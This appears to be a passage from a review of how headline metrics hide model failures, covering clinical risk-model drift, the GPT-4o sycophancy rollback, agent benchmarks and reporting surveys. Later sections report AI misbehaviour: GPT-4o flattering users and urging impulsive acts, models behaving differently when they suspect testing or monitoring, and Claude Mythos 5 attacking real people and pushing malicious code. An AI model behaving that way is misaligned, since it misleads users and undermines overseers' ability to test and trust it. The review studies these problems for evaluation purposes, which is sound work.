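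Miscalibration can have causes other than a different base rate. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested a model of severe thirst on 152 later patients. The rate of severe thirst and the patients' characteristics had not changed significantly, and AUC was 0.88. Even so, the predictions were too high on average and too extreme, so adding a constant would not have fully corrected them. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a thyroid cancer model had an AUC near 0.90 at a second hospital but predicted 63% more cases than occurred, and its predictions were also far too extreme.

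### When AUC changes too

AUC can also fall while calibration stays about the same. In *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* (2024), Dong, Sinha and colleagues trained five models on UK heart operations from 2012 to 2016. They tested these models and EuroSCORE II on 69,891 operations from January 2017 to March 2019. AUC fell for all six models. For logistic regression, it fell by about 0.024 from a starting value of 0.831, while calibration did not significantly worsen.

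This is a real exception, but the evidence for stable calibration is weaker than it looks. Dong and colleagues measured calibration by the average gap between predicted and observed rates. Fewer than 3% of patients died, so a model that overstated every risk by half would have a gap of only about 1.4 percentage points. (The study also gives EuroSCORE II an average gap of 36 points, which is impossible for scores that average about 3% when about 3% of patients die. The scores in that calculation must have been on a different scale.)

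AUC also varies between hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test of a COVID-19 mortality model on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Based on those results, the model's AUC in a new group would probably fall between 0.63 and 0.87. Its calibration varied even more, ranging from over four times as many predicted deaths as actual deaths to about half as many.

A lower AUC doesn't always mean a model has got worse. If a hospital's patients are very similar, their risks are close together and harder for any model to rank. Across 104 models for cardiovascular disease, median AUC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data, and about a third of the fall came from the new patients being more alike.

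The direction of a calibration error can also differ between datasets. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, published in 2026, examined a model of severe tooth loss built on a 2016 US health survey. On the 2016 data, the model had an AUC of 0.864 and predicted almost exactly the right number of cases. On the same survey in 2024, its AUC was 0.850 and it predicted 27% more cases than occurred. On a different US survey, its AUC was 0.868 and it predicted 26% too few. The three AUCs alone give little reason to suspect either error.

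### Alerts, net benefit and monitoring

Calibration drift matters most when a hospital acts on a fixed risk threshold. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained separate models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on older records from each of two German hospitals, a community hospital and a specialist heart and diabetes centre. They then ran the models on records from later years, up to 2021. AUC did not change significantly for any of the six models, but calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at the community hospital and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre.

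At the community hospital, the share of patients who would have triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although the share with sepsis was 1.7% in both years. Alerts per sepsis case therefore rose from about seven to about ten. Longer patient records probably contributed, because the models had more observations to draw on. Alert rates at the heart centre stayed steady, even though records grew longer there too.

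Yet net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones, did not change significantly at either hospital. One likely reason is that the community hospital's calibration errors were mainly at high predicted risks, while its threshold for a sepsis alert was only 2.7%. A patient whose predicted risk is 40% instead of 30% gets an alert either way. The low threshold also gives false alerts little weight, with about 36 of them counting as much as one missed sepsis case. With that weighting, the extra alerts reduced net benefit by less than a tenth of its maximum possible value.

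The conclusion that the models stayed equally useful therefore depends on false alerts being nearly harmless. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues warn that too many alerts can make staff less responsive. If nurses start to ignore alerts, each extra one does more harm, but net benefit gives every false alert the same weight.

A surge in alerts may be what makes a hospital act. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after which the hospital temporarily switched it off. A slower drift could go unnoticed for years. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy*, a 2026 appraisal of models for antibiotic resistance, recommends against assuming that a model is stable if it isn't continuously monitored. It adds that an uncalibrated model can still be useful at a fixed cutoff tested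 on outside data.

Davis and colleagues also tested automatic monitoring. They built models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery from 2013 records of US veterans, then followed the models through 2023. The full dataset covered 1.74 million operations. A program tracked each model's calibration and recalibrated the model when calibration got worse. It recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. This kept the death and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy. The readmission model regained both calibration and accuracy, but it then identified a smaller share of readmitted patients than it had at the start. As with the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, repairing calibration made another measure worse, so a hospital needs to check several measures after each update.

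### Drift that differs between groups

Calibration can be good overall but poor for some patients. Davis and colleagues compared men with women and Black patients with White patients. The original pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients. Recalibrating it on the whole population improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap.

Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so they dominated any update based on all patients. Recalibrating the pneumonia model improved its calibration more for men than for women. Without updates, the calibration gap between the sexes shrank, but only because the predictions for men got worse.

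The gap in scores between groups can also stay flat while a model gets worse. The original readmission model deteriorated at similar rates for Black and White patients, so the gap between them stayed stable. Reporting each group's score beside the gap reveals the deterioration.

### Searching for patients whom the average hides

Most medical records include sex and race, but a model may fail on patients who share something nobody recorded. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, weight and symptoms, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on the scanner and the urgency of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The model had apparently used information about these factors more than the appearance of the bones.

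Statisticians call a clue like the scanner type a spurious correlation, because it predicts the outcome in one dataset but may mislead elsewhere. Models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, so many researchers had thought that such clues rarely do much harm. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging can produce this pattern in accuracy.

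Their method, OODSelect, searches for parts of a new dataset where the pattern reverses. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on images from four sources to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. They then recorded which of 71,433 images from a fifth source each model got right. OODSelect gives every new image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize

corr(accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on selected images) + λ(*S* − total weight)²,

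where corr is the correlation across models, *S* is the number of images to select and λ sets how strictly the search must keep to that number. The researchers used some of the models for the search and different ones to test the result.

Accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all the new X-rays, but −0.60 with accuracy on a selected set of 55,000 of them. The team repeated the search on other datasets and recorded the largest selection with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower. The size of that selection ranged from 6% of the new data, for sketches of objects, to about 75%, for the chest X-rays. For tissue images used to detect cancer, from two hospitals, it was about 25% and 40%.

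Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, who says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The correlations alone don't support a claim that strong. A correlation of −0.3 means that models with better average scores tended to do somewhat worse on the selected images, but it doesn't show that the best model came last.

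### Whether the selected patients form a real group

Selecting a large subset of images can also exaggerate how many patients are affected. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 X-rays right and model B gets 70. Both are right on 60, only A on 20, only B on 10, and neither on 10. If someone removes the 20 that only A got right, B gets 70 of the remaining 80 right and A gets 60. Saying that A fails on 80% of patients would be misleading, because the models differ on only 10 of those 80 images.

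Reversing the order of hundreds of models that played no part in the search is much harder. Salaudeen and colleagues also found that random selections kept the strong positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so OODSelect had not simply picked hard cases. Selections of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict. The chest X-ray result also held when the search and the test used different families of models, although the strength of the correlation changed.

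These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on quirks of particular models. But the search and the test used the same images, so the checks don't show that the pattern would recur in new patients. Wrong labels could also explain the result, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label and be counted as wrong. The check on the hardest images doesn't rule this out, because nearly all models fail on those. Chest X-rays are also difficult to label. In a study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, seven radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52.

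Patient records give some evidence that the selected X-rays represent real groups of patients. The selected X-rays differed significantly from the full set in sex, race, medical devices and some lung conditions, but the differences were not always large. For example, 68% of the selected images fell into one category of disease in the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% of all images, so a doctor could not identify the selected patients by that condition alone. When the researchers asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart in other datasets, the answers were unreliable. For example, a selection of everyday photographs was described as "x-ray or radiographic".

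A selection from OODSelect is best treated as a starting point for further testing. A hospital could look for a feature that the selected cases share, define a group by it and test the models on new patients from that group. Most hospitals can't practically run the search themselves, because it used between 710 and 4,200 trained models per dataset, but the team has published its selections.

### What follow-up studies cannot separate

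Following a model over time can show that its predictions have become wrong, but usually not why. During the EuroSCORE study, patients, operations and care all changed at once. Changes in record-keeping can also look like changes in health. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect that their sepsis and delirium models drifted partly because they relied on diagnosis codes, which hospitals may apply differently over time. The researchers defined kidney injury by laboratory results instead.

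Harm to patients is also mostly inferred from the models' inaccurate probabilities. None of the studies in the review by Alabi and colleagues reported injuries directly caused by using a model, and most did not measure the burden of alerts.

Using a model can also change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of an illness, and doctors respond with a treatment that halves that risk. 100 patients fall ill instead of 200, so the model seems to overstate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital then recalibrates the predictions to 10%, doctors may stop giving the treatment that kept the rate low.

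AUC can mislead in the same way. In the earlier example of two groups with risks of 10% and 30%, AUC was 0.656. If the model helped doctors choose to treat the second group, and treatment lowered that group's rate to 10%, AUC would fall to 0.5 and the model would look worthless. Self-fulfilling predictions cause the opposite error and make a harmful model look accurate.

Studies that apply a model to old records, like those of the veterans' hospitals and the two German hospitals, largely avoid this problem because doctors never saw the predictions, but they also can't show what would happen if doctors used the model. *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) describes a study that used data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions to simulate the use of models that predict death and kidney injury. The researchers found that using a model can damage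 its own later performance and that of other models. A hospital that monitors a model therefore needs to record who received treatment because of a prediction, as well as who fell ill.

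## Chat assistants and agents in use

Unlike hospitals, which eventually learn which patients fell ill, developers of chat assistants rarely have a record of outcomes, so they judge an update by tests before release and by how users react. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days of releasing it, although both the test results and users' reactions had been good.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

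On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

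OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. This update added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

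Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which cover areas such as maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, mostly looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test that compared ratings, preferences and usage between the old version and the new one, which it gave to a small number of users. These users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process.

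The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom said after talking to the model that it felt slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas.

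The offline evaluations missed the sycophancy because their test data had too few cases that would reveal it. The A/B test missed it because the people rating the replies were the people being flattered, and someone who enjoys a reply has little reason to mark it down. The ratings may even have risen as the replies became more sycophantic, since OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were also used in both the training and the A/B test, so the test was not an independent check on the training. Neither post gives scores, so it is unclear whether the metrics stayed flat or improved.

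OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat issues such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some updates early. The episode gives good reason to take testers' unease seriously, but it doesn't show how often such unease is a false alarm.

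### Why a flip rate is not enough

Many sycophancy tests ask a model a question, push back on its answer and ask again. The flip rate is the share of answers that change. Suppose two models each get 50 of 100 questions right, and each changes 20 answers when the user objects. Both have a flip rate of 20%, but one corrects 20 wrong answers and rises to 70% accuracy, while the other abandons 20 right answers and falls to 30%.

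*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) found that two models responded differently when users pushed back on their answers to arithmetic problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. It showed its working in 15% of replies without pushback and in 70% to 91% with four of the six polite forms of pushback. About 85% to 94% of the replies with working ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answers without showing working. When the user stated an opposing opinion, it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones.

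The study ran about 760,000 such exchanges with 11 models. It compared each one with an otherwise identical control that left out the user's objection, because models sometimes change an answer when merely asked again. Without the objection, Haiku 4.5 still changed its answer up to 26% of the time on some arithmetic problems, and a plain flip rate would count those changes as sycophancy.

The type of pushback also affects which model looks worse. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often four models changed their verdict on moral questions under pushback than in the control.

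| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, rankings based on stated opinions had almost no correlation with rankings based on disputes (−0.01). A developer could therefore make a model look better or worse than a rival just by choosing the wording. Requiring a yes-or-no answer also affected the results, because pressure often moved models towards "no" however the researchers phrased the question.

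Averages also hide where models are most easily swayed by opinions. Opinions swayed Sonnet 5 by 25.5 points on average, but by 91.7 points on ten questions where its answers had varied between attempts. Users are most likely to want an independent opinion in uncertain cases like these. But for the three models that opinions swayed most, about half of the total effect came from questions they had answered the same way every time.

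Huang and Zhang compared their method with 14 earlier ones. Nine of these fully scored changed answers against a correct answer, and none had an exact control without the pushback. Huang and Zhang's own tests used only one sentence for each kind of pushback, and their moral questions came from a single English collection. Tests that check whether a model changes its answer would also miss much of what went wrong in April 2025, because a model can encourage an impulsive plan without changing any of its answers.

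### Simulated failures in agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, often using software tools. Pandey also simulated agent failures. In one simulation, a recommender produced 100 outputs a week and became repetitive over five weeks. The outputs came from 20 categories of content in the first two weeks, eight in the next two and three in the last. Accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88, while a diversity score, calculated as categories divided by outputs, fell from 0.20 to 0.03.

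The accuracy is flat because Pandey fixed it in that range to imitate a pattern from production systems. All four of the paper's experiments use artificial data, although Pandey describes the data as public benchmarks in the limitations section. The experiments can still test whether Pandey's proposed metrics respond to a failure.

One of those metrics is entropy, which Pandey uses to detect falling diversity in outputs. It barely changed, from 0.965 in the first week to 0.973 in the fourth, although 12 of the 20 categories had disappeared by then. The published values fit a formula that divides by the logarithm of the number of categories still in use, so an even spread over three categories gets the same perfect score of 1 as an even spread over 20. Dividing by log 20 every week would show the decline, with values of about 0.97 in the first week, 0.68 in the fourth and 0.32 in the fifth.

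Pandey's accounts of real systems are better evidence that such failures happen, though they include few numbers. In one case, a service that supplied user profiles kept timing out, and the system filled the gaps with old or default values. The logs showed no errors, but wrong approvals rose for one group of requests. In another, a system under heavy load switched to a simpler model to meet its time limit, which kept response times within target but made its decisions worse. Counting incomplete profiles or uses of the simpler model would have revealed these problems without waiting for accuracy to fall.

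### How many incidents are silent

Bajaj cites Pandey's flat accuracy as empirical evidence of evaluation blindness, even though it was an input to a simulation. Bajaj's own evidence is the 53% figure mentioned earlier. The 36 incidents behind it come from court documents, regulators, company reports, academic papers and the press. In 19 of them, no alert fired, and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. (The collection also has 14 composite incidents, which Bajaj excludes from this figure.)

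The 53% is weak evidence about failures in general, because the incidents are not a random sample. If an alert fires and an engineer fixes the problem in ten minutes, the case is unlikely to reach a court or a newspaper. Leaving out such cases makes the silent share too high. Failures that nobody discovered are also missing, which makes the share too low. The sizes of both errors are unknown, so the true share could be well above or below 53%.

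The classification also determines part of the result. Bajaj sorts incidents by cause and counts all five evaluation failures as silent by definition, because the part that broke is the one that should have detected the problem. Without those five, 14 of 31 incidents (45%) were silent.

A second person, Pandey, labelled 20 of the incidents by type of failure and agreed with Bajaj on all 20. Bajaj alone judged which incidents were silent. Bajaj also cites a paper by Pandey in support of the argument, and discloses this connection.

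"Silent" also covers more than failures that leave a headline metric flat. In one well-known case, a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Nobody was measuring the accuracy of the citations, so there was no score to stay flat. The sources also include the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people but involved ordinary accounting software. The collection is useful as a list of ways to miss a failure, but not as an estimate of how often headline metrics fail to show one.

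### Task success and rare violations

The main metric reported for an agent is usually its success rate on a set of tasks. Suppose one agent always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks, while another has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt. Both have a 60% success rate. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but the second has only about an 8% chance of solving any given task five times in a row.

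Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this kind of consistency as (2*p* − 1)², averaged over tasks, where *p* is the success rate on a task. The predictable agent gets 1 and the unpredictable one gets 0.04. They ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistance and one for customer service. Agents often failed tasks they had solved on another attempt. Over 24 months of model releases, up to mid-2026, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more.

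Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations),

where severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a severe one. In the customer-service benchmark, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

Rabanser and colleagues keep the safety score out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks would cause 100 catastrophes a day at 10,000 tasks a day, yet its safety score would be 0.99. If safety counted for a quarter of the overall score, those catastrophes would lower it by only 0.0025, and a tiny improvement in consistency would offset that drop.

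Keeping safety separate doesn't fully solve the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. An agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks and an agent with minor violations in 4% both score 0.99. A buyer also needs the number of violations at each severity level, which Rabanser and colleagues report alongside the score.

A test must also include enough attempts for rare violations to occur. The customer-service benchmark has 26 usable tasks, so five runs give 130 attempts. If a violation happens independently in 1% of attempts, there is a 27% chance that it never appears. Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to identify violations, so some may have gone uncounted.

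Programming tests can also hide risk. If an agent writes 100 programs and 80 do their job, the success rate is 80% whether none of those 80 has a security hole or 40 do. Reporting security separately helps, but the most useful number is the share of programs that both work and are secure, and the separate rates may not determine it. If 80% work and 60% are secure, that share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. A benchmark should therefore test each program for both and report the share that passes both tests.

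### Whether agent-safety benchmarks measure more than capability

A separate safety benchmark may not fully solve the problem of rare violations, because its score can partly reflect how capable a model is. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four such benchmarks using up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

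R-Judge's main metric is F1, which leaves out true negatives. Since 52.7% of its records are unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.527, for an F1 of 0.69. That is higher than the F1 of five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

Some R-Judge scores reflect capability more than others. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with scores on the MMLU knowledge test, while the share of safe records that a model labelled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. A team that tracked F1 could mistake a more knowledgeable model for a safer one.

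AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a better safety score than one that succeeds. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smaller models, had the best AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models with results on three of the benchmarks. It also had one of the worst scores for resisting planted instructions, and it labelled 96% of R-Judge's safe records as unsafe. A high AgentHarm safety score can therefore mean that a model refuses harmful tasks or that it isn't capable enough to complete them.

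AgentHarm measures more than incompetence. After adjustment for general knowledge, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of jailbreak resistance. Because the two tests measure similar behaviour, this is evidence that AgentHarm captures compliance with harmful requests, but not that it measures safety in general. The result applies only to models that could complete AgentHarm's tool-using tasks.

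More knowledgeable models were not consistently safer. Knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success on customer-service tasks, but −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The negative correlation weakened to −0.16 when the researchers expanded the sample to 40 models. R-Judge and AgentHarm scores seemed to trade off across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. The benchmarks seem to measure more than capability, but they measure different things, so a good score on one is little reason to expect a good score on another.

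### Models that recognise a test

A safety score is also hard to interpret if the model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, and researchers look for it in the model's written reasoning and internal activity.

Suppose one model breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, whether or not it suspects a test. A second model breaks it in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 20% when it doesn't. If both models recognise every test case, both have a measured violation rate of 1%, however many cases the test has. If the second model recognises only 90% of the cases, its measured rate is 2.9%, still far below the 20% that users might see. This is blindness by test data, because the test has few or no cases that the model mistakes for real use.

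The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between AISI and Anthropic about why models newer than Claude Mythos 5 behaved better in tests. The possible explanations are better training and awareness of being evaluated, and because either would improve the score, the score can't be used to tell them apart.

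The same uncertainty applies to Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, the version available to everyone, which has stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's safety report on the model. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%.

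This doesn't mean that the model would have misbehaved in 43% of cases if it had thought they were real. Some of the choices may have had nothing to do with safety, and the judge may have misread the model's internal activity. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust the safety results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

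A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also go along with worse behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the AISI test it was taking. When the researchers recreated the incident in simulation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. But it also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

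If tests can't show how a model will behave in use, developers rely more on monitoring its use. They often have another model review the agent's actions and written reasoning. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its tests of unreleased models, several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

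## What published evaluations report and leave out

Developers can monitor their own systems, but buyers, doctors and other outsiders usually have to rely on published evaluations. A headline metric that misses a failure does them less harm if the same publication includes a measure that detects it. For example, the risk model that doubled every prediction kept the same AUC, but a calibration plot would have shown the error. Several surveys have counted how often publications include such measures.

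### Text and image research

In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues sampled 200 papers from leading conferences. Half came from the 2017 to 2021 meetings of ACL, a language conference. The other half dealt with images, with 75 papers from CVPR between 2019 and 2021 and 25 from the 2021 meeting of MICCAI, a medical imaging conference. All but five evaluated a machine-learning model.

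The researchers grouped the metrics by the errors that affect them. They put accuracy and F1 in different groups, for example, because F1 ignores true negatives. They also recorded whether the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, and whether each paper reported error bars or statistical significance.

Of the 195 papers with evaluations, 76 (39%) used accuracy or a closely related metric, and 74 (38%) used F1 or a score for how well a predicted region of an image overlaps the correct one. A total of 175 papers (90%) tested on data from the same distribution as their training data, and only 53 (27%) tested on any other kind. Just 31 papers (16%) reported statistical significance, and 26 (13%) reported error bars. Error bars were more common in medical imaging papers (10 of 25) than in CVPR papers (6 of 73).

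Most of the popular metrics treat different kinds of error alike. Over half of the medical-imaging papers used measures of distance from the correct value, such as mean squared error, which don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. A system that measured every tumour 5 mm too small would score the same as one that measured every tumour 5 mm too large.

Hutchinson and colleagues also noticed that papers rarely broke results down by group, analysed errors or showed examples of what the model did. They gave no counts for these, but if their impression is right, readers had little chance of spotting a failure that averaging had hidden.

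### Whether practice has changed

Later surveys show little improvement in statistical reporting. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from papers published between 2018 and 2024. Of these benchmarks, 81.3% used exact matching against a correct answer for at least part of their scoring, and 40.7% used no other method. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the older sample, between 16% and 29% of papers reported significance or error bars, depending on how many reported both. The comparison is loose because the later survey covers papers that introduce benchmarks, while the older one covers research papers in general.

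Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, used a language model to search 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% reported accuracy at ICML, a general machine-learning conference, and 61.3% did at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC. At each conference, under 15% reported the Brier score and under 5% reported log loss, both of which respond to miscalibration. The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand, so these shares are approximate.

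Evaluation practice has changed most in text generation. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers from 2020 to 2025. The share using an LLM judge rose from less than 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. BLEU still appeared in 81.5% of translation papers, and COMET has been the second most common translation metric since 2022, so researchers have mostly added newer metrics without dropping BLEU. The added metrics give readers another chance to notice a failure that BLEU misses.

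LLM judges are harder for readers to assess. Only 16% of the 2025 papers, about a third of those that used an LLM judge, compared the judge with human ratings. Even those comparisons cover only the errors in the rated outputs.

### Claims that compressed models match their originals

A compressed model can have the same accuracy as its original while many individual answers change. Singh examined whether readers could check published claims that the two are equivalent. Singh registered the rules in advance, then collected 17 claims: seven from papers on compression methods, seven from official model cards (documents that describe released models) or blogs, and three from vendors' documentation. One turned out to be ineligible because the recorded quotation did not appear in the source, which left 16.

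None of the 16 declared an equivalence margin, the largest difference at which the two models would still count as equivalent. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and the other six gave measured results rather than limits set beforehand. Readers therefore couldn't tell what result would have counted against the claim.

None of the sources released question-by-question outputs for the tasks its claim covers, though three released them for other tasks. Without these outputs, nobody outside the organisation can calculate churn. Releasing them would be easy, since the outputs for a few thousand questions take up a few megabytes.

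Five claims could not be assessed numerically. Four either lacked necessary information, such as the number of test questions or the original model's score, or gave their main evidence only as a chart without readable numbers. The fifth was about image captions with graded scores, and Singh's calculation handles only right-or-wrong answers, so that case reflects a limit of the method more than a gap in the source.

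Singh assessed the evidence for the claims and did not judge the models themselves. The review calls no claim false, and Singh thinks several are very probably correct. Ten of the 11 assessable claims came from evaluations with enough questions to test equivalence within two percentage points. The other came from the paper that introduced GPTQ, whose evaluation used 1,838 questions when Singh's formula called for 2,010. That formula assumed a churn of 13.0%, and the evaluation would have been large enough if churn were below about 11.9%. Most of these evaluations were therefore large enough, but readers lacked an equivalence margin and the individual answers. Sixteen claims are too few to estimate how common these omissions are.

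### Cardiovascular risk models

*Discordance between reported discrimination and translational-readiness evidence in AI-based ASCVD prediction* (Liu, Arena and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 studies of AI models that predict the risk of cardiovascular disease caused by fatty deposits in the arteries. The studies were published between January 2020 and March 2026, and the review assessed one main model from each.

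The review found a usable AUC or C-index (a related measure for models that predict when an event will happen) for 98 of the models. It found an interpretable measure of calibration for only 42, and an assessment of clinical usefulness for 51. Researchers had tested only 18 on patients from a different place, institution or period.

The figure of 98 partly reflects how Liu and colleagues selected studies. Their automatic screening looked for numerical performance measures, and they later excluded 25 reports that lacked basic information. The count for clinical usefulness is also uncertain because they define it inconsistently. Their main definition requires net benefit or something equivalent, but a table suggests that comparison with an established risk score might be enough.

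Models with a higher AUC had not been evaluated more completely. Across 96 models, the correlation between AUC and the number of gaps in the evidence was −0.08. Liu and colleagues warn that some researchers may have checked calibration without reporting it, but a doctor reading the paper cannot tell whether they did.

Three other medical reviews found calibration reported for fewer than half of the studies or models they covered. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease* found it reported in 31 of 69 studies. *Identification of undiagnosed valvular heart disease in the community* found it reported for 11 of 33 models, and clinical usefulness was assessed for only one tool. In *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes*, a minority of the 26 studies reported calibration, and three assessed usefulness with net benefit.

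*Characterization of Models for Identifying Physical and Cognitive Frailty in Older Adults* is an exception. It found that 20 of 24 studies of people with diabetes reported some check of calibration. Most of the models it covered used logistic regression, so the researchers who built them may have come from a statistical tradition in which such checks are routine.

The table compares the three fields.

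| | Text and image research | Compressed language models | Cardiovascular risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Hutchinson and colleagues | Singh | Liu and colleagues |
| Sample | 195 papers | 16 claims | 101 models |
| Usual headline evidence | Accuracy, F1 or overlap | Small change in benchmark accuracy | AUC or C-index |
| Evidence that could reveal a hidden failure | Test data unlike the training data: 27% | Answers to individual questions: 0% | Calibration: 42% |

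The percentages aren't comparable because each survey looked for something different. Still, readers of cardiovascular studies had the best chance of noticing the main failure in their field, since calibration plots show directly when predicted risks are too high. Readers of the compression claims could not have measured churn.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

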